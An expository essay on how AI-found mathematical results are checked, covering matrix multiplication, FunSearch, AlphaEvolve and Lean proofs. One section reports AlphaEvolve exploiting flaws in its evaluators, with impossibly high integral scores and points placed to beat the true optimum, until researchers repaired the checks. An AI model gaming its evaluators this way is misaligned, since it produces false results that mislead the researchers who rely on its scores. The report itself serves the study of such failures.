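In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system that searches over programs, found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The method uses complex numbers. It also works for real matrices, but the intermediate products may be complex, and a computer needs several real multiplications for each complex one. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon avoided this problem with a method that uses "48 non-complex multiplications", in a paper cited by *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025). Anyone can check either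 method by adding up 48 three-way products at each of the 4,096 positions, using complex arithmetic for AlphaEvolve's.

### Could fewer multiplications be enough?

AlphaEvolve's result also shows that failing to find a better algorithm does not prove that none exists. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor had found more than 14,000 different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and reported none with fewer. This did not establish 49 as the minimum, because AlphaTensor could use only small whole numbers as coefficients, which ruled out any method with complex coefficients. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that this restriction might make the system miss efficient algorithms.

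A correct table with 48 rows proves that 48 multiplications are enough. No single table can prove that 47 are not enough, because that requires ruling out every possible table with 47 rows.

Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, cite proofs that multiplying two 2×2 matrices requires at least seven multiplications and that Strassen's method is essentially the only one that uses seven. The 3×3 case was still unsettled when they wrote. The best known method used 23 multiplications, and the best general proof showed only that at least 19 were necessary.

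### Accuracy and speed

The identity assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually round. Imagine a machine that keeps four significant digits, and let a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 100,000. The correct value of c₁₂ is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = 1, which the schoolbook method returns. Strassen's method first computes b₁₂ − b₂₂ = −99,999, which the machine rounds to −100,000. Then m₃ = −100,000 and m₅ = 100,000, so their sum, c₁₂, is 0. Both methods pass the 64-entry check, so finding this difference requires a separate study of rounding. Fawzi and colleagues did not search for methods that limit such errors, but they named numerical stability as a possible future target.

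An algorithm's speed has to be measured. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded AlphaTensor for finding methods that ran quickly on a particular chip, either an Nvidia graphics processor or one of Google's AI chips. They timed each method on matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks. The best methods used as many multiplications as two rounds of Strassen's method, and more additions, but ran faster because the compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip, could merge their operations more efficiently. Methods tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

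In a LessWrong discussion titled *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, a commenter suspected that the speed-up on the Nvidia chip came from quirks of the compiler, and that nobody had worked hard to optimise the competing algorithms. Fawzi and colleagues partly agree, since they also credit the algorithm's fit with the compiler. The timings look reliable, since they are medians over 200 runs that varied little. But they apply to a particular combination of chip, compiler and matrix size, and a new version of the compiler could change the algorithms' ranking even if their coefficients stayed the same.

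### A search that people can follow

Kauers and Moosbauer found equally short tables without a neural network. Their method starts from a correct table and repeatedly changes it in ways that keep it correct. The basic change, which they call a flip, applies to two products that share a factor.

Suppose a method computes ab and ab′, then adds ab to an output X and ab′ to another output Y. A flip replaces the product ab with a(b + b′). The new method adds a(b + b′) to X, subtracts ab′ from X, and still adds ab′ to Y. The total added to X is ab + ab′ − ab′ = ab, as before, and Y is unchanged. The new method uses the same number of multiplications, but one of its products is different, so it may allow changes that the old one did not.

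Some methods allow a reduction, which saves a multiplication. If a method computes ab, ab′ and a(b + b′), it can skip the third multiplication and use the sum of the first two products instead. Kauers and Moosbauer represent all correct methods for a given size as points in a flip graph, with flips and reductions as the links between them. Their program follows links at random until it finds a reduction, then continues from the shorter method. Reductions are much rarer than flips, but common enough for the program to reach good methods in a reasonable time.

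With this procedure they matched the best known number of multiplications for every combination of matrices with dimensions up to five, and improved on it in four cases. They also found more 47-multiplication methods for 4×4 matrices modulo 2. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor had lowered the record from 98 multiplications to 96, and they lowered it to 95. They announced this within the same month in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵* (2022), which prints the method as a table of matrices, so readers could check it the same way they could check AlphaTensor's.

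Fawzi and colleagues had written that AlphaTensor could handle a much larger space of algorithms than "either human or combinatorial search". Flip-graph search is combinatorial, and it did at least as well on every size up to five. AlphaTensor's tables were still correct, but their correctness is not evidence of how AlphaTensor compares with other systems. That requires comparing the searches themselves. Even this comparison needs some care, because a random walk on a flip graph can start from any correct method, including one that a network found. We therefore can't tell from the results alone how far flip graphs would have got without AlphaTensor.

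With a flip graph, the way a result was found can also justify it. Each flip or reduction preserves correctness, so a full record of the steps from the schoolbook method would prove that the final method works. The record is unnecessary here, though, because adding up the rows of the final table is much simpler and also guards against bugs in the search program.

*Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication* (Chen and Kauers, 2025) applies the technique to a problem that mathematicians understand much better, to learn about the search itself. Multiplying p₀ + p₁z by q₀ + q₁z seems to require four multiplications. Karatsuba's algorithm needs only three, because the middle coefficient, p₀q₁ + p₁q₀, equals (p₀ + p₁)(q₀ + q₁) − p₀q₀ − p₁q₁. The paper shows that flips lead to this algorithm. Tests of this kind give some idea of how seriously to take a search that finds nothing, but they don't prove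 that there was nothing to find. Work on matrices has also continued, for example in Kauers and Wood's *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025) and *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025).

### Very large matrices

All these tables are for small matrices. For very large N×N matrices, mathematicians study the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which is the smallest power of N that describes how the number of operations grows, up to an arbitrarily small margin. A table with R products for n×n matrices proves that ω is at most log R / log n, so Strassen's method gives 2.81 and a 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices gives 2.79. More theoretical work had lowered the bound to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent cannot be less than 2, since the answer alone has N² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

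In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that ω is at most 9/4. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics OpenAI released that month, describes a 13-page argument that bounds ω without constructing an algorithm for any particular size. The proof shows that suitable tables exist but doesn't contain one, so a reader has to check the reasoning instead of adding up rows.

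Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, both supplied the missing explicit algorithms before the end of the month. Pass's construction, like OpenAI's proof, starts from polynomial multiplication, which needs unusually few multiplications. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications, so two polynomials with two coefficients each need three, as in Karatsuba's algorithm.

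Suppose we want to multiply the same polynomial A by P₁, P₂ and P₃. Pass's first step is to compute only two products:

- X = A(P₁ − zP₂)
- Y = A(P₂ − zP₃)

Then X + zY = AP₁ − z²AP₃, because the terms with P₂ cancel. If the polynomials are short enough, AP₁ and z²AP₃ occupy different coefficients, so both can be read off. The remaining product, AP₂, equals Y + zAP₃, so two multiplications give all three products.

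There is a catch, because P₁ − zP₂ is one coefficient longer than P₁, and the additional length cancels the gain. But in a longer chain, with c multiplications instead of two, a stretch of zeros separates the first and last results. Pass, generalising a step in OpenAI's proof, hides part of one more product in this gap. Now c multiplications give c + 2 results, which is enough to come out ahead. Repeating the trick in many variables at once, and then converting the result into a method for matrices, gives any exponent above

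(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the old record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4 as c grows.

Each such algorithm rests on a fixed identity of the same kind as Strassen's. In principle someone could write the identity out and add up the rows, but it would be far too large to do this in practice. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its hidden overhead is so large that nobody would ever run it. Although the algorithm is explicit, people can trust it only by following the argument that builds it. A table is useful as a certificate only if it is small enough for a person or a computer to check.

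OpenAI's proof covered complex numbers, and the new proofs extend the bound to every field, meaning every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) did this in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) uses a simpler argument that avoids part of the theory behind OpenAI's proof. An error in that part of the theory would not affect the simpler argument, so different proofs are a better reason for confidence than several people reading the same one.

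Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the ingredients in their proof could bring the bound below 9/4. A different kind of argument might still have led to a faster algorithm.

### Proving that nothing faster exists

OpenAI ruled that out on 24 November 2026 with a second AI-written proof, which shows that ω is exactly 9/4. This surprised the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson more than the faster method did. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he writes that proving any lower bound on ω above 2 had seemed hardly easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the number of multiplications is at least a constant times N², such as 2.5N², and a constant factor doesn't change the exponent.

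The proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, and it does this by contradiction, as Maier (2026) outlines in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, someone could use it to shrink certain networks of small linked tensors, which test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated shrinking would eventually make these networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists.

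The manuscript is 111 pages long, and nobody can check its conclusion by multiplying out brackets. OpenAI also wrote the proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and that two separate checking programs accepted it.

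The manuscript also contains a lower bound for matrices of a fixed size, which the formal version leaves out. Multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. This bound is strong for large matrices, but it exceeds 2.5n² only when n is greater than 625. For 4×4 matrices it gives a minimum of 12, which is too low to settle whether 48 can be improved on.

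## What does FunSearch's scoring program establish?

AlphaTensor outputs a table of numbers, whereas FunSearch, another DeepMind system, produces short programs. A scoring program runs each one and grades the result. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) reports using FunSearch mainly on two problems. In the first, which concerns sets of points, a good score amounts to a proof, but in the second, which concerns packing items into bins, it only shows how a program did on some test cases.

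### How the search works

The researchers write the scoring program, or evaluator, and a skeleton, which is a program that is complete except for one function. A language model writes that function over and over, in rounds of four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
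2. The language model continues the prompt with a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and scores the output. FunSearch discards any version that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid output.
4. The surviving version joins the database with its score, and can become a parent in a later round.

The database consists of separate populations of programs, called islands. FunSearch periodically clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each from a good program on a surviving island, so that the whole search doesn't get stuck on one mediocre idea. The published results took around a million samples from the language model.

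The language model is the opaque part of the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe it uses little context about the problem and see it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical analysis, likewise describes the method as generating candidates and testing them, and expresses doubt that the model understood the mathematics. The model did contribute to the search, since the results were clearly worse when Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced it with random edits to the code.

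### Checking a cap set

The first problem is about points whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, with addition modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection of such points in which no three distinct points add up to zero in every coordinate. For any two points, exactly one third point brings the sum to zero. To check a set, one can therefore work out this third point for each pair and see whether it is in the set.

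The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form six pairs:

| Pair | Third point |
|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | (0,2) |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | (2,0) |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | (2,2) |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | (2,2) |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | (1,2) |

None of these third points is in the set, so the set is a cap set. Each third point contains a 2 because two different points made of 0s and 1s must differ in some position, and there the third point must have a 2 to bring 0 + 1 up to 3. The same is true in any number of dimensions, so the 256 points with eight coordinates that are all 0 or 1 form a cap set in dimension 8. Mathematicians had improved on this with a set of 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

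The skeleton for this problem goes through all 6,561 points in dimension 8 in order of priority and adds each one unless it would sum to zero with two points already chosen. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities, so a poor function produces a small cap set, but not an invalid one. The evaluator then tests the finished set again and returns its size.

A set of 512 points has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. A sceptic can write a short program to check them all and confirm that the 512 points are distinct. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that only 4 of 140 runs found a set this large. The other 136 runs are no reason to doubt the result, because one valid set is enough.

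*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) counts the result as a priori knowledge, which does not depend on observation, but credits it to the mathematicians who verified the set rather than directly to FunSearch's output. Few people would look up 130,816 points by hand, so in practice the verification also needs a computer, though not the one FunSearch used.

### How large can a cap set be?

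The check proves that the largest cap set in dimension 8 has at least 512 points, but it does not establish whether one with 513 exists. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. This gives a simple upper limit for dimension 8. The first two coordinates divide the points of any cap set in dimension 8 into nine groups. Within each group, the other six coordinates form a cap set in dimension 6, so each group has at most 112 points and the whole set has at most 9 × 112 = 1,008.

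FunSearch's low success rate matters when judging whether its best result is the maximum. Had the researchers stopped after ten runs, they would have had about a three in four chance of missing the 512-point set, and they might have mistaken a smaller set for the largest possible. Similarly, a 513-point set could exist even though 140 runs failed to find one.

The check also doesn't measure the abilities of a system that produces the set. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which reimplements FunSearch, warns that any model trained since the original paper may have had the record-breaking program in its training data. If such a model produces a set of 512 points, the set is just as valid, but the model may have copied it.

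The check also doesn't settle how important the result is, and people who accept the 512 points can still disagree about that. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, announced the first discoveries made with language models on open problems in the mathematical sciences. Ernest Davis, who had also questioned the role of AI in the knot theorem, wrote in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the excitement was unwarranted and the contribution to mathematics not unusually great.

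### What a readable program adds

Written out in full, the cap set is a list of 4,096 digits, but the function that generates it is only a few dozen lines long. By reading the function, the researchers found that a point's priority changes when certain pairs of positions, such as the second and the last, hold the same digit. They used this pattern to write out a construction by hand, made of four groups of 128 points. One group contains the points with no zeros in which at least two of three particular pairs of positions match. There are 2⁸ = 256 points without zeros, and half of them meet the matching condition.

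This description is much easier to study than a list, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that it resembles the best cap set in dimension 6. But it doesn't explain why no three points from the four groups add up to zero. To know that none do, people still have to run the check or find a proof.

Reading the code was more useful in a related problem, which is to find how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. Their size in dimension n is roughly Cⁿ, where C is unknown. Mathematicians get lower bounds on C from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The code that built this set treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and the researchers confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. Fewer than 1% of full-size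 admissible sets of this type have that symmetry.

The researchers then restricted the search to symmetric sets. There are far fewer of these, so FunSearch could handle larger cases, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also credits these symmetries with improving the search. *X-evolve* (2025) later reached 2.2203 with another system based on language models. The best upper bound is 2.756, which still leaves a wide range for the exact value.

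The symmetry is the kind of hint Duede describes, because the new bounds depend only on checking each admissible set and the theorem that turns such a set into a bound on C.

### Rules for packing bins

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the sizes of later items are known. The bins all have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch's language model writes a function that scores the bins for each new item, and the evaluator uses it to pack some sample instances and counts the bins used.

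Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the resulting rules on two kinds of instances. The OR-Library ones are standard benchmarks whose item sizes are spread evenly over a range. In the Weibull ones, sizes cluster around a typical value, as they often do in real scheduling problems. Scores are the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum:

| Test instances | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
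| OR-Library, 120 items | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR-Library, 1,000 items | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On the Weibull problem, all ten runs of FunSearch found a rule that beat best fit. The search was far more reliable here than for cap sets, but its results are less secure. The evaluator establishes how many bins a rule used on particular instances, which anyone can confirm by running the rule again, but how the rule will do on other instances is a prediction. Success on fresh instances of the same kind is good evidence for that kind, and *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) found FunSearch's rule still ahead of best fit when it repeated the OR-Library tests. These results are not evidence about items with a different distribution of sizes.

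In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five rules written by language models and five designed by people on 6,064 bin-packing instances from 12 datasets, most of them unlike the training instances. Best fit came first overall. One of FunSearch's OR-Library rules came second and another came eighth, although the eighth-placed rule won outright on one dataset. The rule that FunSearch had evolved for Weibull instances came last, using on average 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with about 6% more for best fit. On Weibull instances like those used in training, the same rule did as well as FunSearch's developers had reported.

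Sim and colleagues also searched for instances that would favour each rule. For nine of the ten, they found 100 instances on which that rule beat all the others. Choosing the right test set can therefore make almost any of these rules look best.

### Readable code that does not explain itself

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable". *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) tested this claim by analyzing the bin-packing rules.

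The OR-Library rule that came second in the benchmark is a list of thresholds for packing items of size 20 to 100 into bins of capacity 150. If an item can go into a bin and leave a gap of 7 or less, the rule puts it there, preferring tighter fits. Otherwise it uses the first bin where the gap would be more than 21, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 units left and another has 90. Best fit chooses the bin with 75 and leaves a gap of 15, which is wasted because no item is that small. The threshold rule chooses the bin with 90, leaves 30, and saves the other bin for an item that fits it better.

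This explanation also shows where the rule will do badly. If all the items have size 10, best fit puts 15 in each bin. The threshold rule stops at 12, because a thirteenth would leave a gap of 20, so it needs 25% more bins. The rule also needs many items. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit does better with fewer than about 90 items, presumably because the items that would have filled the space left by the threshold rule never arrive.

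The Weibull rule is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. For an item of size s and a bin with b units left, where c is the most space left in any bin, it computes

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

It makes this number negative unless the item fits the bin exactly. It then subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, so where an item goes depends partly on the order in which the program lists the bins.

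Herrmann and Pallez, who are specialists, could read every line of the code but could not work out from it what the Weibull rule does. They had to study it as one would a neural network, by running it on 50,000 items and comparing each choice with that of a simple rule that always uses the emptiest bin. Roughly, the Weibull rule takes an exact fit if there is one. If not, it puts the item in the emptiest bin already in use, provided that this leaves a gap of more than about 20, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code.

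Once they understood both rules, they replaced them with a simpler rule that has two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight enough fit and one for a large enough gap. With thresholds chosen for each kind of instance, the new rule used about 0.7% fewer bins than FunSearch's threshold rule and 0.1% fewer than the Weibull rule. All their experiments, including the choice of thresholds, ran within minutes on a laptop. They acknowledge that it may have helped to know in advance that something could beat best fit, which FunSearch had shown.

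### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, rewrites whole programs of up to several hundred lines. It found the 48-multiplication method for multiplying 4×4 matrices. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. They wrote an evaluator for each problem and ran AlphaEvolve in two main ways.

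In *search mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for a good object. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the language model can thus lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. The programs are often hard to interpret, but the final object can still be checked. In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that must build an object of any size, and the evaluator averages its scores over a range of sizes.

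AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. For example, it packed 11 unit cubes into a larger cube with a side of about 2.895, down from the previous best of 2.912. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) also lists an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though proving it optimal takes a separate argument.

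AlphaEvolve fell far short on some problems. One asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums never go beyond 2 in either direction. Mathematicians had already proved that the longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve found one with 200 terms, and one with 380 after the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try. It also found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but since it missed so much here, that is weak support for them.

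### Searches that exploit the evaluator

A search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep programs that score highly because of a mistake in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". In their first experiment, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated its integrals numerically. The search always ended up with highly irregular functions for which the estimates were wrong and the scores impossibly high. The researchers would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which had worked well on similar problems.

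They repaired another evaluator during the project. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. Mathematicians had already found the answer, a curve that bulges upwards between a series of corners. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each of which gives a point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. But a straight line between two corners passes below the bulge, through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and scored better than the true optimum.

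The new evaluator used the facts that the curve never falls as the share of links rises and that its slope is never more than 3. Each network therefore sets a ceiling on the curve. The ceiling is flat to the left of the network's point and rises with slope 3 to the right. The evaluator measured the area that lies below every ceiling, which cannot be less than the area under the curve. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct answer.

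The researchers caught the mistake because they knew the optimum. On an open problem, they hope to beat every known result, so a false score from a faulty evaluator can look like a discovery.

Rounding is another weakness. For a problem that depends on where a function last changes sign, the researchers wrote a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Exactness was essential in a problem about points and lines, since a point that misses a line by a tiny amount is not on it. For that problem, the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but excluded arrangements that don't fit on a whole-number grid.

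For a problem about infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, the search might have exploited numerical errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100. AlphaEvolve then found seven cylinders that touched to within an error of about 10⁻²³. Because the error is not zero, turning such an arrangement into a proof takes further work. The researchers could do this for spheres in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an approximate arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record, and simple mathematical results show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. For a problem about evenly distributed points on a sphere, the researchers accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. Some of these would improve on published results, but the researchers call them candidates and leave the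 proof for later.

Even correct scores from an evaluator can suggest a false conclusion. One problem is to find sets of N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime p, that have few different sums and few different products. The best known construction keeps both counts to about N^(3/2). For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The counts were correct, but after analysing the construction, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the sets being relatively small and would disappear as N grew.

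### From many primes to all of them

Results in generalizer mode need more than a score, because the evaluator can try only a limited number of sizes. One such problem concerns Kakeya sets. In a three-dimensional grid of p³ points, with coordinates modulo a prime p, a Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. The aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, with

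p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. It slightly improves on the best earlier bound.

Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, an AI system for mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes, which gave them some confidence in the proof. To be certain, they used a third system, AlphaProof, to formalize the proof in Lean.

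In four dimensions this no longer worked, and the researchers had to check Deep Think's proof by hand. The proof used elliptic curves, an advanced topic in number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. It also gave only an approximate formula for the size of the sets, so they couldn't compare it with exact counts.

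## What does it show when Lean accepts an AI-written proof?

For Kakeya sets in three dimensions, AlphaProof's formal proof covered every prime of the right kind, including those nobody had tested. AI systems have since written Lean proofs of some famous theorems. A few are millions of lines long, and nobody has read them from start to finish. Lean's acceptance of such a proof shows that a particular formal statement follows from a few standard axioms, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind or that the paper published with the code is correct.

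### How the check works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with types. Every object in Lean has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. Proving a statement means constructing an object of that type, called a proof term. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

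Suppose h is a proof of "A and B", and we want to prove "B and A". The right half of h has type B and the left half has type A, so the pair (right half, left half) has type "B and A". If someone submits the halves in their original order, the kernel computes the type "A and B", which doesn't match "B and A", and rejects the proof. The kernel checks longer arguments the same way. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that the number has the property.

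Some steps are calculations. In Lean, 2 + 2 and 4 both unfold to the fourth number after 0, so the rule that everything equals itself is enough to prove 2 + 2 = 4. One of Lean's commands proves the equation with a very short term and leaves the calculation to the kernel. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* uses this example to show that the length of a term and the work of checking it are unrelated.

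Few people write proof terms by hand. Instead, a person or an AI system writes commands, such as one that simplifies an expression, and other parts of Lean convert these into a term. That software is complicated and may contain mistakes, but the kernel should reject any faulty term it builds. The term is a certificate, like the factors of Fermat's number. Its author's honesty and competence don't matter, because the kernel computes the same type for a given term whether it came from a mathematician, a neural network or a forger.

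Every proof needs some starting points. Lean allows authors to add any axiom they like, even the theorem they are supposed to prove, so a reader has to know which axioms a proof uses. Lean lists them on request. The sample settings for a checking tool on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit three:

- *Propositional extensionality* treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- *Quotient soundness* applies when someone sorts objects into groups by some relation, and makes the groups of related objects equal.
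- *Choice* picks an element from any type that has at least one.

The list of axioms also shows whether an author has written "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which Lean allows with a warning.

Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory stays consistent after one adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, go further and show that Lean and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean therefore assumes slightly more than standard set theory. In practice, mistakes are much more likely to come from sources other than these foundations.

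### Is it the right statement?

Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, sets out four questions in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) for anyone who is told that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it take advantage of a bug in Lean's kernel?

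Lean's reference manual also distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. The kernel can check only whether the proof is valid.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a plausible attempt to write this in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles the definition without error, but the statement is false. It omits the requirement that a, b and c be positive, and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

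People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A translation that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) constructs an example in which a text defines m as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. The text then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. But x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so there is no such m, and r is undefined. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses it makes m equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

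A Lean expert can usually judge a short statement quickly if its terms come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose definitions human experts have checked. For example, one of OpenAI's October 2026 results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the result's formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for trickery.

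Other statements need far more code. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof. The company Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement draws on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of over 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families.

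Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it. The proof does rule out one kind of mistake. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a wrong definition had left one off, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove. The proof would not reveal that mistake unless the theorem also included the claim that every group on the list is simple. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work, which also uncovered 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

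An earlier project went much worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales counts this among the milestones of AI formalization, but Lean users who read the code criticized it harshly. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader could not find any of these formalizations without a fatal error. Another reader found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Mathlib already had. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

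Smaller mistakes are also easy to make. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind the pages of a website written by AI. Six versions of the kernel accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

### Does the code compile?

Someone has to run a Lean proof to check it, and this takes a lot of work for the largest proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, more than 13 million lines long, that a swarm of AI agents had written in 11 days. By comparison, Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people some 20 work-years.

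Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat code. AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files, so Buzzard put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but he soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code compiled there, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. Buzzard had refused to make any claims about the proof until the code compiled.

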